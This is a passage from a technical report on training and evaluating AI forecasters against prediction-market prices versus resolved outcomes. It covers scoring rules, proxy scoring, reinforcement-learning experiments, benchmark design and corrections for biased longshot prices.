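This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A forecaster who has learned to say 4.8% for a 1% event loses about 0.023 nats per question. The same 3.8-point error on a 50% event, saying 53.8%, loses only 0.0029 nats. The forecaster would have to be off by 10.6 points on a 50% event to lose 0.023 nats.

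For an event with a 1% chance, even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of 0.0099 on the Brier score and 0.056 nats on the logarithmic score. Learning the price instead raises the Brier loss by 15% and the logarithmic loss by 41%. A developer who trains on longshot prices and checks only the average Brier score could easily miss the damage.

Grading against a price also has a larger effect under the logarithmic score. A forecaster who correctly says 1% when the price is 4.8 cents scores 0.038 nats worse than one who copies the price. When graded against outcomes, the same forecaster would score 0.023 nats better on average.

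Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that the two scores can also disagree when the target is right. For a 5% event, a forecast of 1% beats one of 9.5% on the Brier score because it is half a percentage point closer. But it does much worse on the logarithmic score, losing 0.041 nats in expectation instead of 0.014. Researchers should therefore use the same scoring rule for prices and outcomes when testing whether prices change a ranking.

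### When a substitute target preserves the ranking

Statisticians have studied substitute targets, or proxies, in other fields. In *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, Holzmann and Klar (2021) start from the fact that the difference between two forecasters' scores is linear in the outcome. The expected difference therefore stays the same if the proxy has the same average as the outcome, given the information behind the forecasts. This holds for both the Brier and the logarithmic score. If the proxy is also less noisy than the outcome, the comparison is more precise.

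Their example simulates 1,000 daily forecasts of how much a financial asset's price will fluctuate and compares the correct statistical model with three simpler ones. When they measured each day's fluctuation from a single daily return, the test statistics in favor of the correct model were between 0.8 and 1.0, too small to be significant. When they used returns over five-minute intervals, the statistics rose to between 3.5 and 4.0. An unbiased market price would help in the same way, because it is much less noisy than an outcome.

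A calibrated price can still be biased in this sense. Suppose the price is 5 cents on a group of questions, half with a 2% chance and half with an 8% chance, so the price is right on average. One forecaster gives the correct chance for each question, and another always says 5%. Scored against the price, the second has zero squared error and the first has 0.0009, but the first does better by 0.0009 on average when both are scored against outcomes. For the price to give the same ranking as outcomes, it must be right on average within each half separately.

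Witkowski and colleagues prove a similar condition for the squared difference between a forecast and a proxy. Reporting the true probability is the unique best strategy if and only if the proxy's average equals the true probability, whatever that probability is. Individual proxy values can differ from it. The outcome itself meets this condition, since the outcome of an event with a 5% probability is always 0 or 1 but averages 0.05.

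They also tested a proxy on 98 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The proxy was the average of all the forecasts on a question, moved away from 50% because such averages tend to be too cautious. They tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs, using between 1 and 30 questions. With up to four questions, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes. With 30, they estimate that the proxy identified the better forecaster 73% of the time and outcomes 82%. The proxy's success rate seemed to be leveling off, which they took as a sign of bias. As in training, a proxy helps most when few questions have resolved, and its bias matters more as outcomes accumulate.

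With 30 unresolved questions, proxy scores predicted who would eventually win on those same questions 71% of the time, as often as outcome scores from 30 other questions did. A proxy may therefore be more useful for judging who is ahead on the current questions than for judging who forecasts better in general.

### Correcting a proxy with known errors

If a proxy is biased but its error rates are known, a grader can correct the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, consider a Yes-or-No label that is sometimes wrong. Let e₁ be the chance that the label is No when the event happens, and e₀ the chance that it is Yes when the event doesn't happen. Let S(Yes) and S(No) be the scores that the forecast would get under each outcome. When the label is Yes, the surrogate score is

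[(1 − e₀) × S(Yes) − e₁ × S(No)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

When the label is No, the two outcomes swap places in the numerator, and so do the two error rates. The expected surrogate score equals the score against the true outcome, so the ranking stays the same.

The method works poorly with longshot prices. A grader could turn a price into a label by drawing Yes with a probability equal to the price. The denominator is then the average price of events that happen minus the average price of events that don't. Suppose half of the contracts are correctly priced at 2 cents and half at 8 cents. The average price is 6.8 cents for events that happen and 4.9 cents for those that don't, so the grader divides by 0.019, which multiplies the noise in the label by about 50. If all the prices are the same, the denominator is zero and the method fails.

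The correction also requires the label's errors to be unrelated to the forecast, given the outcome. This condition fails when the AI forecaster and the market react to the same misleading news, or when the forecaster was trained on the market's prices. The cross term then remains in the corrected score.

Finally, the error rates have to be estimated. *Replication Markets* (2020), which uses the method to score predictions of whether scientific studies will replicate, calls this the remaining challenge. *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, by Liu, Wang and Chen, estimates the error rates without any outcomes, from the forecasters' reports and knowledge of which answer is more common. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the resulting scores reflected true accuracy better than those from earlier methods that also used no outcomes. But the estimate relies on forecasters making independent mistakes. Models trained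 on the same prices will agree because they have learned the same errors, and the method would count their agreement as accuracy. Grading such models therefore requires at least some resolved questions to measure the bias.

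## Experiments that train AI forecasters on prices or on outcomes

Developers have trained AI forecasters on market prices and on outcomes, but nobody appears to have trained the same model both ways on the same questions and scored both versions on outcomes. The main study of price training also graded its models on prices, so it shows that a small model can learn to predict market prices, but not whether the model also learned the market's errors. Outcome training is better supported, although some of the tests exclude the longshots where a subsidy would matter most.

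### Training small models on Polymarket prices

Levy trained three versions of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each of the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, another AI system searched the web and wrote a short news summary. The model read the question, the resolution rules and the summary, then gave 16 answers. GRPO, the training method described in the previous section, made the better answers more likely. Each model trained on each question once.

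The reward was the negative cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with the price in place of the outcome. Even a forecast that exactly matches the price receives −0.69 at 50 cents and −0.20 at 5 cents. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% would normally receive minus infinity, so Levy set a floor of −5.

Levy trained each size twice and compared the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that received the same summaries but no extra training. The last row is a simple baseline that isn't in the thesis.

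| | Average reward before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |
| Always answering 50% | −0.69 | |

The small models clearly improved, but Claude was a weak baseline, since it barely did better than answering 50% every time. The floor may partly explain Claude's low score. If a contract trades at 0.6 cents, a forecast of 0% scores −5 and a forecast of 1% scores −0.04. The Qwen models could learn from the rewards to avoid 0% and 100%, but Claude had no such feedback. If Claude gave one of those answers to one question in twenty, that alone would lower its average score by about 0.25, more than the gap between it and the smallest Qwen model.

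It is also hard to tell how much the models learned about individual questions. If the average price was 15 cents, a model could score −0.42 by answering 15% every time. The thesis doesn't report this baseline. Levy instead interprets the similar final scores of the three model sizes as a sign that the short summaries limited what any model could do. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did.

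The models did use the summaries. One question was whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by July 11, 2025. The summary contained the false claim that it had, and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6 cents.

### Graded on prices as well

The final scores come from the last 128 questions of the training run, and Levy graded those against prices too. As the previous section showed, such a test favors a model that copies an inflated price over one that makes a more accurate forecast. Choosing the busiest markets doesn't remove this problem, because high trading volume limits the price error that a liquidity reward can sustain but not the error caused by locked capital.

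In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, Levy regrets not testing on questions from a later period than the training questions. Four of the eight summaries with leaked prices, mentioned earlier, belonged to this experiment. Levy calculates in the same note that they could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, averaged over all 512 questions. If all four were among the last 128, the limit would be 0.16, still smaller than the gap to Claude.

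### Known probabilities and coin flips

Before training on prices, Levy ran an experiment to see how much the randomness of outcomes slows learning. It used grade-school arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one model for how close it came to the correct answer. For a second model, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and drew the target at random, so an answer of 30 gave a target of 100 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third model only for writing its answer in the right format.

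After 512 problems, the model trained on correct answers got about 75% right, compared with 67.5% for the format-only model. Models trained on random results averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concludes that training on random results usually harmed the models, but they scored only one standard deviation below the format-only model. The advantage of knowing the true probability is much clearer, at four standard deviations.

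The experiment is a fair test of noise, but it assumes a perfect market because its price is always exactly right. It also covers probabilities between 25% and 75%, where outcomes are noisiest. A single outcome typically differs from a probability in that range by 43 to 50 percentage points, but from a 1% probability by only 10. The training also divided rewards by their standard deviation, which distorts learning from outcomes much more than learning from known probabilities. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overpriced longshots.

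Levy had also tried real outcomes, using resolved questions from Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. Those models looked up old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of reading news summaries, and eventually answered 50% to everything. Levy blamed the noise in the outcomes. According to the 2026 note, dividing by the standard deviation weakens these results, and Levy regrets not removing it. But the division usually pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100%, so it may not explain why these models settled on 50%. Because the questions and the sources of information both differed, the failure isn't good evidence that prices are the better target.

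The blogger Metal Ivy, who describes an Oxford thesis that used the same method, later switched from training on prices to training on outcomes. In *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, the blogger reports that training on high-volume prices brings fast improvement on similar questions but "generalizes poorly to other types of questions in practice." The blogger suggests this happens because popular questions attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of reasoning for itself. If so, a model trained on prices could copy a subsidized price from articles that quote the odds. The blogger also changed the base model and the research tools, so the better results after the switch can't be attributed to outcomes alone.

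### Training on outcomes

The strongest early evidence for training on outcomes comes from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and in a second experiment added about 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave the model headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score against the outcome. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

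| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The published version of this study reports a small model that was trained on outcomes and beat larger models, although according to Levy's thesis, outcome training had not yet produced one. The small model's improvement over o1 is statistically significant, but the market remained well ahead of both.

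Some of the gain from training could come from learning the answer format or the style of the questions. An earlier paper from the same group, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), tested this by training control models on randomly assigned outcomes. The models trained on real outcomes were 7% to 10% more accurate than the controls, so they had learned something from what happened.

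Outcome training doesn't teach a model to copy a subsidized price, because the price never enters the reward, but the model may still fail to beat the market on longshots. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on every test question, adding a cent to each price for costs. The model made $52 on $433 of bets, and almost all of that profit came from contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents. When the price implied high confidence, the model's bets against the market did no better than chance, so it showed no sign of finding the pricing errors near 0 and 1.

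### How a training step causes overconfidence

Turtel and colleagues found that standard GRPO made their model far too confident. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. When they stopped dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, that share fell to 7.9%. But the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they added penalties for both.

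Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated the effect of the division. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true probability, and rewarded a very simple model with the logarithmic score. With the division, the model learned to answer 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene experiments, and its error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

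The bias also reinforces itself, because the division favors extreme answers more strongly as the model's forecasts become more extreme. Bereket and Leskovec calculate a similar bias for the Brier score, but they ran their training experiments only with the logarithmic score.

A developer could easily miss this flaw, because the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was almost the same with and without the division. A test on longshots could even make the flawed model look good. If an event has a 1% chance and its price is 4.8 cents, the model's forecast of 1% looks like a successful correction of the market, but the model would also forecast 1% for an event with a 5% or a 30% chance.

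The choice of reward also matters for probabilities near zero. Training on outcomes with the Brier score rewards a model for moving away from an inflated price, but does little to keep its forecast from falling to 0% when the true probability is 1%, because that error worsens the score by only 0.0001 on average. The output of one model from Turtel and colleagues described an event's probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and then gave 0.000 as the answer.

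The logarithmic score penalizes that answer much more heavily, as long as developers handle the infinite penalty carefully. Levy's floor of −5 is harmless when the target is a price. When the target is the outcome, the same floor makes 0% the best answer for any event less than about 1.8% likely, because the model loses only 5 points if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which trains a 32-billion-parameter model on outcomes, avoids this by limiting the forecasts themselves to between 0.1% and 99.9%. It also leaves out the division.

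### Results from 2026

In March 2026 Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* how it trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It trained the model on about 10,000 resolved questions, using the Brier score and no division. Research agents gathered background on each question in advance. Mantic tested the model on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, using a logarithmic score rescaled so that always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the test. Always answering 18.8%, the proportion of similar questions that had resolved Yes in the previous quarter, would have scored 22.3.

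Without the background research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. The training questions run to December 2025, months after the test questions were asked, so the model may have learned something about the test period from training.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, letting it do its own searching but blocking prediction market sites. On 265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Training cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any model in that comparison, and the market price scored 0.189.

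Their questions were unusually hard because they excluded any priced below 10 cents or above 90. That filter makes sense for telling strong forecasters from weak ones, but it gave the model no practice on longshots. Lightning Rod Labs' *foresight 32b beats frontier llms on live polymarket predictions* describes a similar filter that kept only questions priced between 5 and 95 cents. The company says most Polymarket questions have prices very close to 0 or 1, often because the event is effectively settled but the market hasn't closed. A developer who wants to study subsidized longshots would need to remove the settled questions and keep the rest.

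Outcome training can also use questions that no market lists, and which therefore have no price to use as a target. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generated open-ended questions from daily news and trained an 8-billion-parameter model that forecast about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Training only on Yes-or-No market questions barely improved open-ended forecasting, but leaving them out made the model worse at market questions. A mixture of the two worked best overall.

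Chai and colleagues train their forecaster on grades from a second language model instead of on prices or outcomes. The second model grades the forecaster's searches, use of evidence and reasoning without knowing the outcome. They argue that training on outcomes rewards luck. In 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions, the attempts with reasoning errors got the right answer about as often as those without. Their 35-billion-parameter model improved from 0.221 to 0.147 on the Polymarket test described earlier, where the market scored 0.134. Most of that gain came before the graded training, when better note management and imitation of example runs brought the score to 0.162. A subsidized price could still influence the training if the forecaster found it while searching and the grader accepted it as good evidence.

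In all three Polymarket tests that compare a trained model with the price, the price was more accurate on average. That is a good reason to want the information in prices, even if some prices are distorted.

### Combining prices and outcomes

Lee and colleagues suggest several ways to use both prices and outcomes. The simplest, which follows from their argument about similar events, is to use prices for rare kinds of question and outcomes for common ones. But rare questions are often about one-off events a year or more away, where locked capital causes the largest errors in prices. Under this rule, the model would learn 4.8% for an unusual event with a 1% chance, and something close to 1% only if the event belonged to a large and familiar group.

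They also suggest rewarding the model for the outcome while penalizing it for straying from the price. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the price and the forecast, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. How far the penalty moves the forecast for a longshot toward the price depends heavily on the reward. The table shows the best forecast for an event that the market overprices by 3.8 cents.

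| Outcome reward | Weight on the penalty | 1% event, priced at 4.8 cents | 50% event, priced at 53.8 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1 | 1.3% | 50.3% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2.9% | 51.9% |
| Brier | 0.1 | 3.3% | 50.6% |
| Brier | 1 | 4.5% | 52.5% |

With the logarithmic reward, the model learns the same fraction of the price's error at every probability. Most of the systems above use the Brier reward, which makes the model learn a much larger fraction of the error on longshots, because the penalty is far more sensitive than the Brier score to small differences near zero. At a weight of 0.1, the model learns about a sixth of the error for the 50% event and three fifths for the 1% event. A developer who tuned the weight on questions near 50% would badly underestimate its effect on longshots.

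Lee and colleagues would give less weight to prices from markets with few participants, because those prices are noisier. Liquidity rewards can undermine this precaution. When a sponsor added rewards to Polymarket's Jesus contract, the number of active market makers more than doubled in a few days, so a rule based on participation would have given the price more weight after the subsidy.

Halawi and colleagues used an older method of combining the targets in their 2024 paper *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, an early attempt to match human crowds. As described earlier, they accepted forecasts within 15 points of the price, on the side of the eventual outcome. When the price is near zero, the accepted range is much narrower if the event doesn't happen. For a contract that costs 4.8 cents, the range is 0% to 4.8% if the event doesn't happen and 4.8% to 19.8% if it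 does.

Suppose the market price is 4.8% and a model's forecasts start out spread evenly from 0% to 20%. A developer then trains the model to imitate the accepted forecasts. If the event has a 1% chance, the accepted forecasts average 2.7%, so the method removes about half of the price's error. But if the price is right, the accepted forecasts average 3.7%, which is too low. The method therefore lowers forecasts on longshots whether or not the market overprices them.

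*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) uses a target that blends the outcome of a merger with the probability implied by market prices a week after the forecast date. The market's share of the target is 30% when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the deal nears completion. This is meant to prevent overconfidence when the result is far off. In prediction markets, the same schedule would give the price the most influence far from resolution, when locked capital distorts it most. An event with a 1% chance, priced at 4.8 cents a year ahead, would get a target of about 2.1% on average, and the error would disappear as resolution approached.

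Lee and colleagues' last suggestion is to show the model the price and reward it only for the outcome. This is the most promising option for subsidized longshots because the model can learn to discount the price. They would also give the model information about the market's reliability. For a subsidized market, that could include the size of the reward pool, the eligibility rules and the time left until resolution.

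Afifi and colleagues tested models that could see the market price. Every model moved close to the market's accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.186 to 0.215, and none reliably beat it. Seeing the price helped several times as much as any training they measured. Outcome training still reduced the calibration error of the model that could see prices from 0.099 to 0.065, so the model learned to improve on how it first used the price. But the data had no contracts below 10 cents, so the model couldn't have learned how to treat longshots.

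### The missing comparison

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same questions and information, one on the price at the forecast date and the other on the outcome, using a training method without the division. The researchers would then score both copies on the outcomes of later questions and report results separately for contracts priced below 10 cents and above 90 cents. They could start by adding unresolved longshots to the environment released by Afifi and colleagues, which already has a price and an outcome for each question.

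The test set would need to be much larger for some errors than for others. Suppose that one copy learns the price exactly and the other learns the true probability. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Brier scores, researchers would need roughly 220 independent contracts if the true chance is 1% and the price is 4.8 cents. They would need about 3,700 if a liquidity reward holds the price of a 5% event at 7 cents. Computing time shouldn't be much of an obstacle, at least for small models, since Levy's runs took two to three hours on a single processor.

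## Grading AI forecasters against prices, and correcting the prices first

Most current benchmarks score AI forecasters against outcomes and use market prices for other purposes, such as judging how hard a question was. Distorted prices do the most harm when forecasts are scored against them, and this matters more now that the best forecasters are about as accurate as the markets. Researchers who have to grade forecasts on unresolved questions can correct the prices first, but the corrections are least reliable near 0 and 1, and a change in reward rules can make them wrong.

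### How current benchmarks use prices

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the other half are about public data series. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that, on market questions, systems on the main leaderboard receive the market's forecast, usually from ten days before their own forecast is due. A separate leaderboard tests models without tools or the market's forecast.

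The benchmark also uses prices to adjust for difficulty, because forecasters who join at different times answer different questions. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the due date. If f is the forecast, m that price and y the outcome, the adjusted score is

(f − y)² − (m − y)²

A negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the price. If the true probability is q, the expected score is (f − q)² − (m − q)², so an error in the price gives every forecaster the same bonus. The bonus cancels out only when everyone answers the same questions. A perfect forecaster gains 0.0014 on a 1% event priced at 4.8 cents and nothing on a correctly priced event.

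Finally, Karger and colleagues still presented the provisional scoring described earlier as the rule in 2025. It is unclear whether the current leaderboard uses it. If it does, a provisional answer can last for years, since one question from September 2025 is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

Only some of these questions come from subsidized markets. Polymarket pays liquidity rewards and Manifold funds automated market makers, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect forecasts without trading.

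*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) uses the market price only as a benchmark. It tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, without showing them the price. It reports a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. This score is more sensitive to price errors on longshots than on events near 50%. If an event with a 1% chance is priced at 4.8 cents, a forecaster who gives the true probability has an expected skill score of 0.13. With the same 3.8-point price error on a 50% event, the expected score is only 0.006.

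Polymarket-Sim, the set of 126 questions described earlier, has a column called "Alpha" whose figures match the market's Brier score minus the agent's. In finance, the word instead means a return above the market's.

| Benchmark | Forecasts scored against | Role of the market price |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Outcomes (until resolution, the crowd forecast under the 2025 rules) | Provisional answer, difficulty adjustment and information shown to models |
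| TimeSeek | Outcomes | Benchmark to beat, hidden from models |
| Polymarket-Sim | Outcomes | Benchmark to beat |
| Prophet Arena (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*) | Outcomes | Benchmark to beat |
| Metaculus FutureEval | Outcomes | None in the score; bots compete with one another and with human professionals |

### AI, human forecasters and the market

In 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans. Metaculus compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions from the spring, hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, bots had been 20 points behind.

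ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these systems, built by Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

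Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from a single exercise in 2024. It adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the participants worked under time pressure and not in teams, although teams of superforecasters do best. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

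Matching superforecasters is also different from beating the market. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous blogger Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores of 527 ForecastBench entries from public data. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price on the due date, and none did significantly better after correction for the 527 comparisons. The test is a little harsh, because someone who copied the price shown ten days earlier would also have scored worse than the due-date price, by 0.0076 on average. The two strongest entries were Cassi's, with an adjusted score of −0.0220, and the superforecasters', with −0.0173. Both look better than the market if tested alone, and others had singled out both before the analysis.

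The price accounts for much of the models' success. ForecastBench ran its own models with and without it, scoring them on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did little more than copy the prices it received, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, bases the conclusion in its title on 25 ForecastBench rounds.

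When forecasters are this close to the market, its price is a poor standard for grading them. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the price had 0.100. Grading the superforecasters against the price would penalize the departures from it that made them more accurate. This is the ranking reversal described earlier, and here it affects the forecasters a benchmark most needs to compare.

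The quality of the answer key also matters most at extreme prices, since half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within 5 cents of $0 or $1. In *TimeSeek*, seven of the ten models beat prices between 40 and 60 cents, but all ten did much worse than prices below 10 or above 90 cents. When Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with those extreme prices by more than 20 points, it beat them only 20% of the time. An extreme price is therefore usually a better guess than a model's unaided forecast. However, the models date from 2025 and early 2026, and a 20-point disagreement is far larger than any plausible subsidy error, so the result doesn't show whether a model that moves a price from 5% to 1% is right.

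### Trading profit as a score

Another way to grade an agent is to let it trade and count its profit. Profit depends on outcomes, so the agent can't make money by copying the price. But in a subsidized market, it can profit without forecasting anything.

Suppose an agent quotes both sides of a 6-cent Polymarket contract, bidding 5 cents and asking 7 cents for 300 shares each. With the $100 daily pool in the earlier example, it earns $25 a day in rewards. If nobody trades with the agent for a month, it earns 255% on the $294 its two orders tie up. Even if other traders sell it 300 worthless shares every day, it still makes $10 a day after losing $15 on the shares. A leaderboard ranked by total profit would place this agent far above one that correctly bet against the contract and earned a few percent.

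Rebates and interest have the same effect on a smaller scale. Polymarket's old rebate on political contracts would have paid a maker $250 for trading 100,000 shares at 50 cents. A trader can also earn interest on a matched pair of Yes and No shares without making a forecast.

To separate forecasting from these payments, a grader can split the profit on each purchase into parts. If the agent buys n shares at price p when the midpoint is m, and each share eventually pays y, then

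profit = n(y − m) + n(m − p) − fees + rewards, rebates and interest

Only the first term depends on whether the agent chose the right side. The second is what the agent gained or lost by trading away from the midpoint, which is usually positive for a maker. If longshots are generally overpriced, an agent can score well even on the first term by selling all of them without reading the questions, so the grader should include that strategy as a baseline.

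A simulation has to use prices at which the agent could have traded. In the invented order book from the first section, the bid is 3 cents, the ask 6 and the midpoint 4.5. If the event has a 5% chance, buying at the midpoint appears to return 11% on average, but an agent that pays the ask loses 17% on average. An agent with the same insight also earns more dollars in a deeper, subsidized order book, so dollar profits from rewarded and unrewarded markets aren't comparable.

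### What to record

A researcher who wants to use prices as provisional answers should save more than one number per contract, because most of the following data can't be recovered later.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Best bid and ask, with their sizes | To calculate the midpoint and see how uncertain it is |
| Depth on each side, within a few cents | To spot a midpoint that rests on distant or tiny orders |
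| Last trade and its time | To detect stale prices |
| Reward pool, price band, minimum order size and start date | To compare rewarded and unrewarded prices |
| Fees, rebates and interest | To adjust for the cost of waiting and to date changes in the rules |
| Scheduled end date | To calculate how long a trader's money is tied up |
| Related markets on the same event | To avoid counting one event many times |

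The midpoint is usually a better choice than the last trade price, which includes the market maker's margin. This margin is larger relative to the price for longshots. In a sample of 600 Polymarket markets, Dubach found a median spread of 18% of the midpoint for contracts below 10 cents and 4% for those near 50 cents. For a 5-cent contract, a trade at the bid or ask would typically differ from the midpoint by almost half a cent.

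One could correct the last price by working out whether the taker bought or sold, but Polymarket's public order-book feed doesn't identify the taker. When Dubach inferred the direction of trades from changes in the book, the result matched the blockchain record 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. The blockchain is a more reliable source for the direction.

The midpoint tells us little when the quotes are far apart. A bid of 1 cent and an ask of 10 cents give a midpoint of 5.5 cents, but the probability of almost any longshot would fit between them. One simple rule is to treat the price as missing when the spread is wider than the midpoint. Averaging several snapshots from the same hour reduces the effect of a single cancelled order.

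### Adjusting for locked capital

The next step is to remove the return that traders demand for waiting. If they require a return of h by the resolution date, after subtracting any interest on the position, a midpoint of m is consistent with any true probability between

1 − (1 − m)(1 + h) and m(1 + h)

For a midpoint of 4.8 cents, a year to resolution and a 4% hurdle, this range runs from 1.0% to 5.0%. The lower end is right if traders have sold the longshot until selling further would return less than the hurdle. Longshots tend to be overpriced, so the lower end is a reasonable starting point for a contract near zero, and the upper end for one near $1.

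The adjustment can give impossible answers. With the same 4% hurdle, a 3-cent contract gets a probability of −0.9%. Even if the event were impossible, a seller at 3 cents would earn only 3.1%, so nobody who required 4% would sell at that price. Someone was willing to, which means the hurdle was too high.

### Recalibrating on resolved questions

The remaining errors are harder to derive from theory, but a researcher can estimate them from questions that have resolved. The usual method fits the line

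logit(q) = a + b × logit(m)

where logit means the log-odds, m is the adjusted price and q the corrected probability. The researcher chooses a and b to give the observed outcomes the best logarithmic score. The intercept a moves every forecast toward Yes or No. If b is above 1, the correction pushes prices away from 50%, which lowers longshots and raises favorites.

The fit must use prices already adjusted for locked capital. If it uses raw prices, a and b will include the average cost of waiting, and the researcher will remove that cost twice.

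Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* uses unadjusted prices to estimate these lines for different subjects and times to resolution. The table applies some of the slopes to prices of 5 and 70 cents, with the intercept set to zero.

| Market and time to resolution | Slope b | 5 cents becomes | 70 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi politics, over a month | 1.73 | 0.6% | 81% |
| Polymarket politics, over a month | 1.08 | 4.0% | 71% |
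| Polymarket politics, 2 to 7 days | 2.08 | 0.2% | 85% |
| Kalshi sports, 2 to 7 days | 1.04 | 4.5% | 71% |
| Kalshi weather, 3 to 6 hours | 0.73 | 10.4% | 65% |

Corrections for long-running political contracts differ greatly between the two exchanges, so a slope from one shouldn't be used on the other. The relative differences are also much larger at 5 cents than at 70. A slope that adjusts mid-range prices only modestly can divide a longshot's probability by eight.

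The zero intercept is only for illustration. In Le's crypto estimates, the intercept is typically about 0.41 above or below zero, which turns 5% into 7.3% or 3.4% even with a slope of exactly 1.

The large number of trades also makes these estimates look much more certain than they are. Le's Kalshi data contain 58.7 million usable trades, but the political ones come from only about 850 events, and all the trades on an event share its outcome. When Le treats each event as a single unit, the standard errors become about 50 times larger, and roughly half of the variation between the estimated slopes is noise. A researcher should therefore group related markets by event and pull each category's slope toward the overall average, more strongly when the category has few events.

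Categories can also be too broad. Within politics on Kalshi, slopes for Electoral College contracts range from 1.53 to 2.87 across different times to resolution, while slopes for Trump administration contracts range from 0.54 to 1.64. A single politics slope fitted mostly to election contracts could move prices for the administration contracts in the wrong direction.

### Using outcomes below 10 and above 90 cents

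The line is least reliable at extreme prices, where subsidies matter most. Le's main estimates exclude trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so applying them to a 2-cent contract assumes that the pattern between those prices also holds outside them. Even if a researcher includes cheaper contracts, the many contracts priced in the middle can largely determine the slope.

Below 10 cents and above 90 cents, it is therefore better to grade forecasters on outcomes alone once enough questions have resolved. For events with a 1% chance that are priced at 4.8 cents, "enough" is roughly the 220 independent events calculated earlier. With fewer outcomes, the researcher can use them to check the line, but 50 events would reveal only a very large error, since estimating a frequency of 3% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 290 events.

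The order in which questions resolve can bias both methods. Many contracts cover whether an event will happen by a certain date, so they can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the deadline. Suppose 1,000 such contracts open in January with a deadline at the end of the year, and 30 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. By July, about 15 contracts have resolved, all of them Yes. A line fitted to only the resolved contracts would make longshots look far too cheap. The sample should include only contracts whose scheduled end date has passed, whether or not they resolved early.

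### A worked correction

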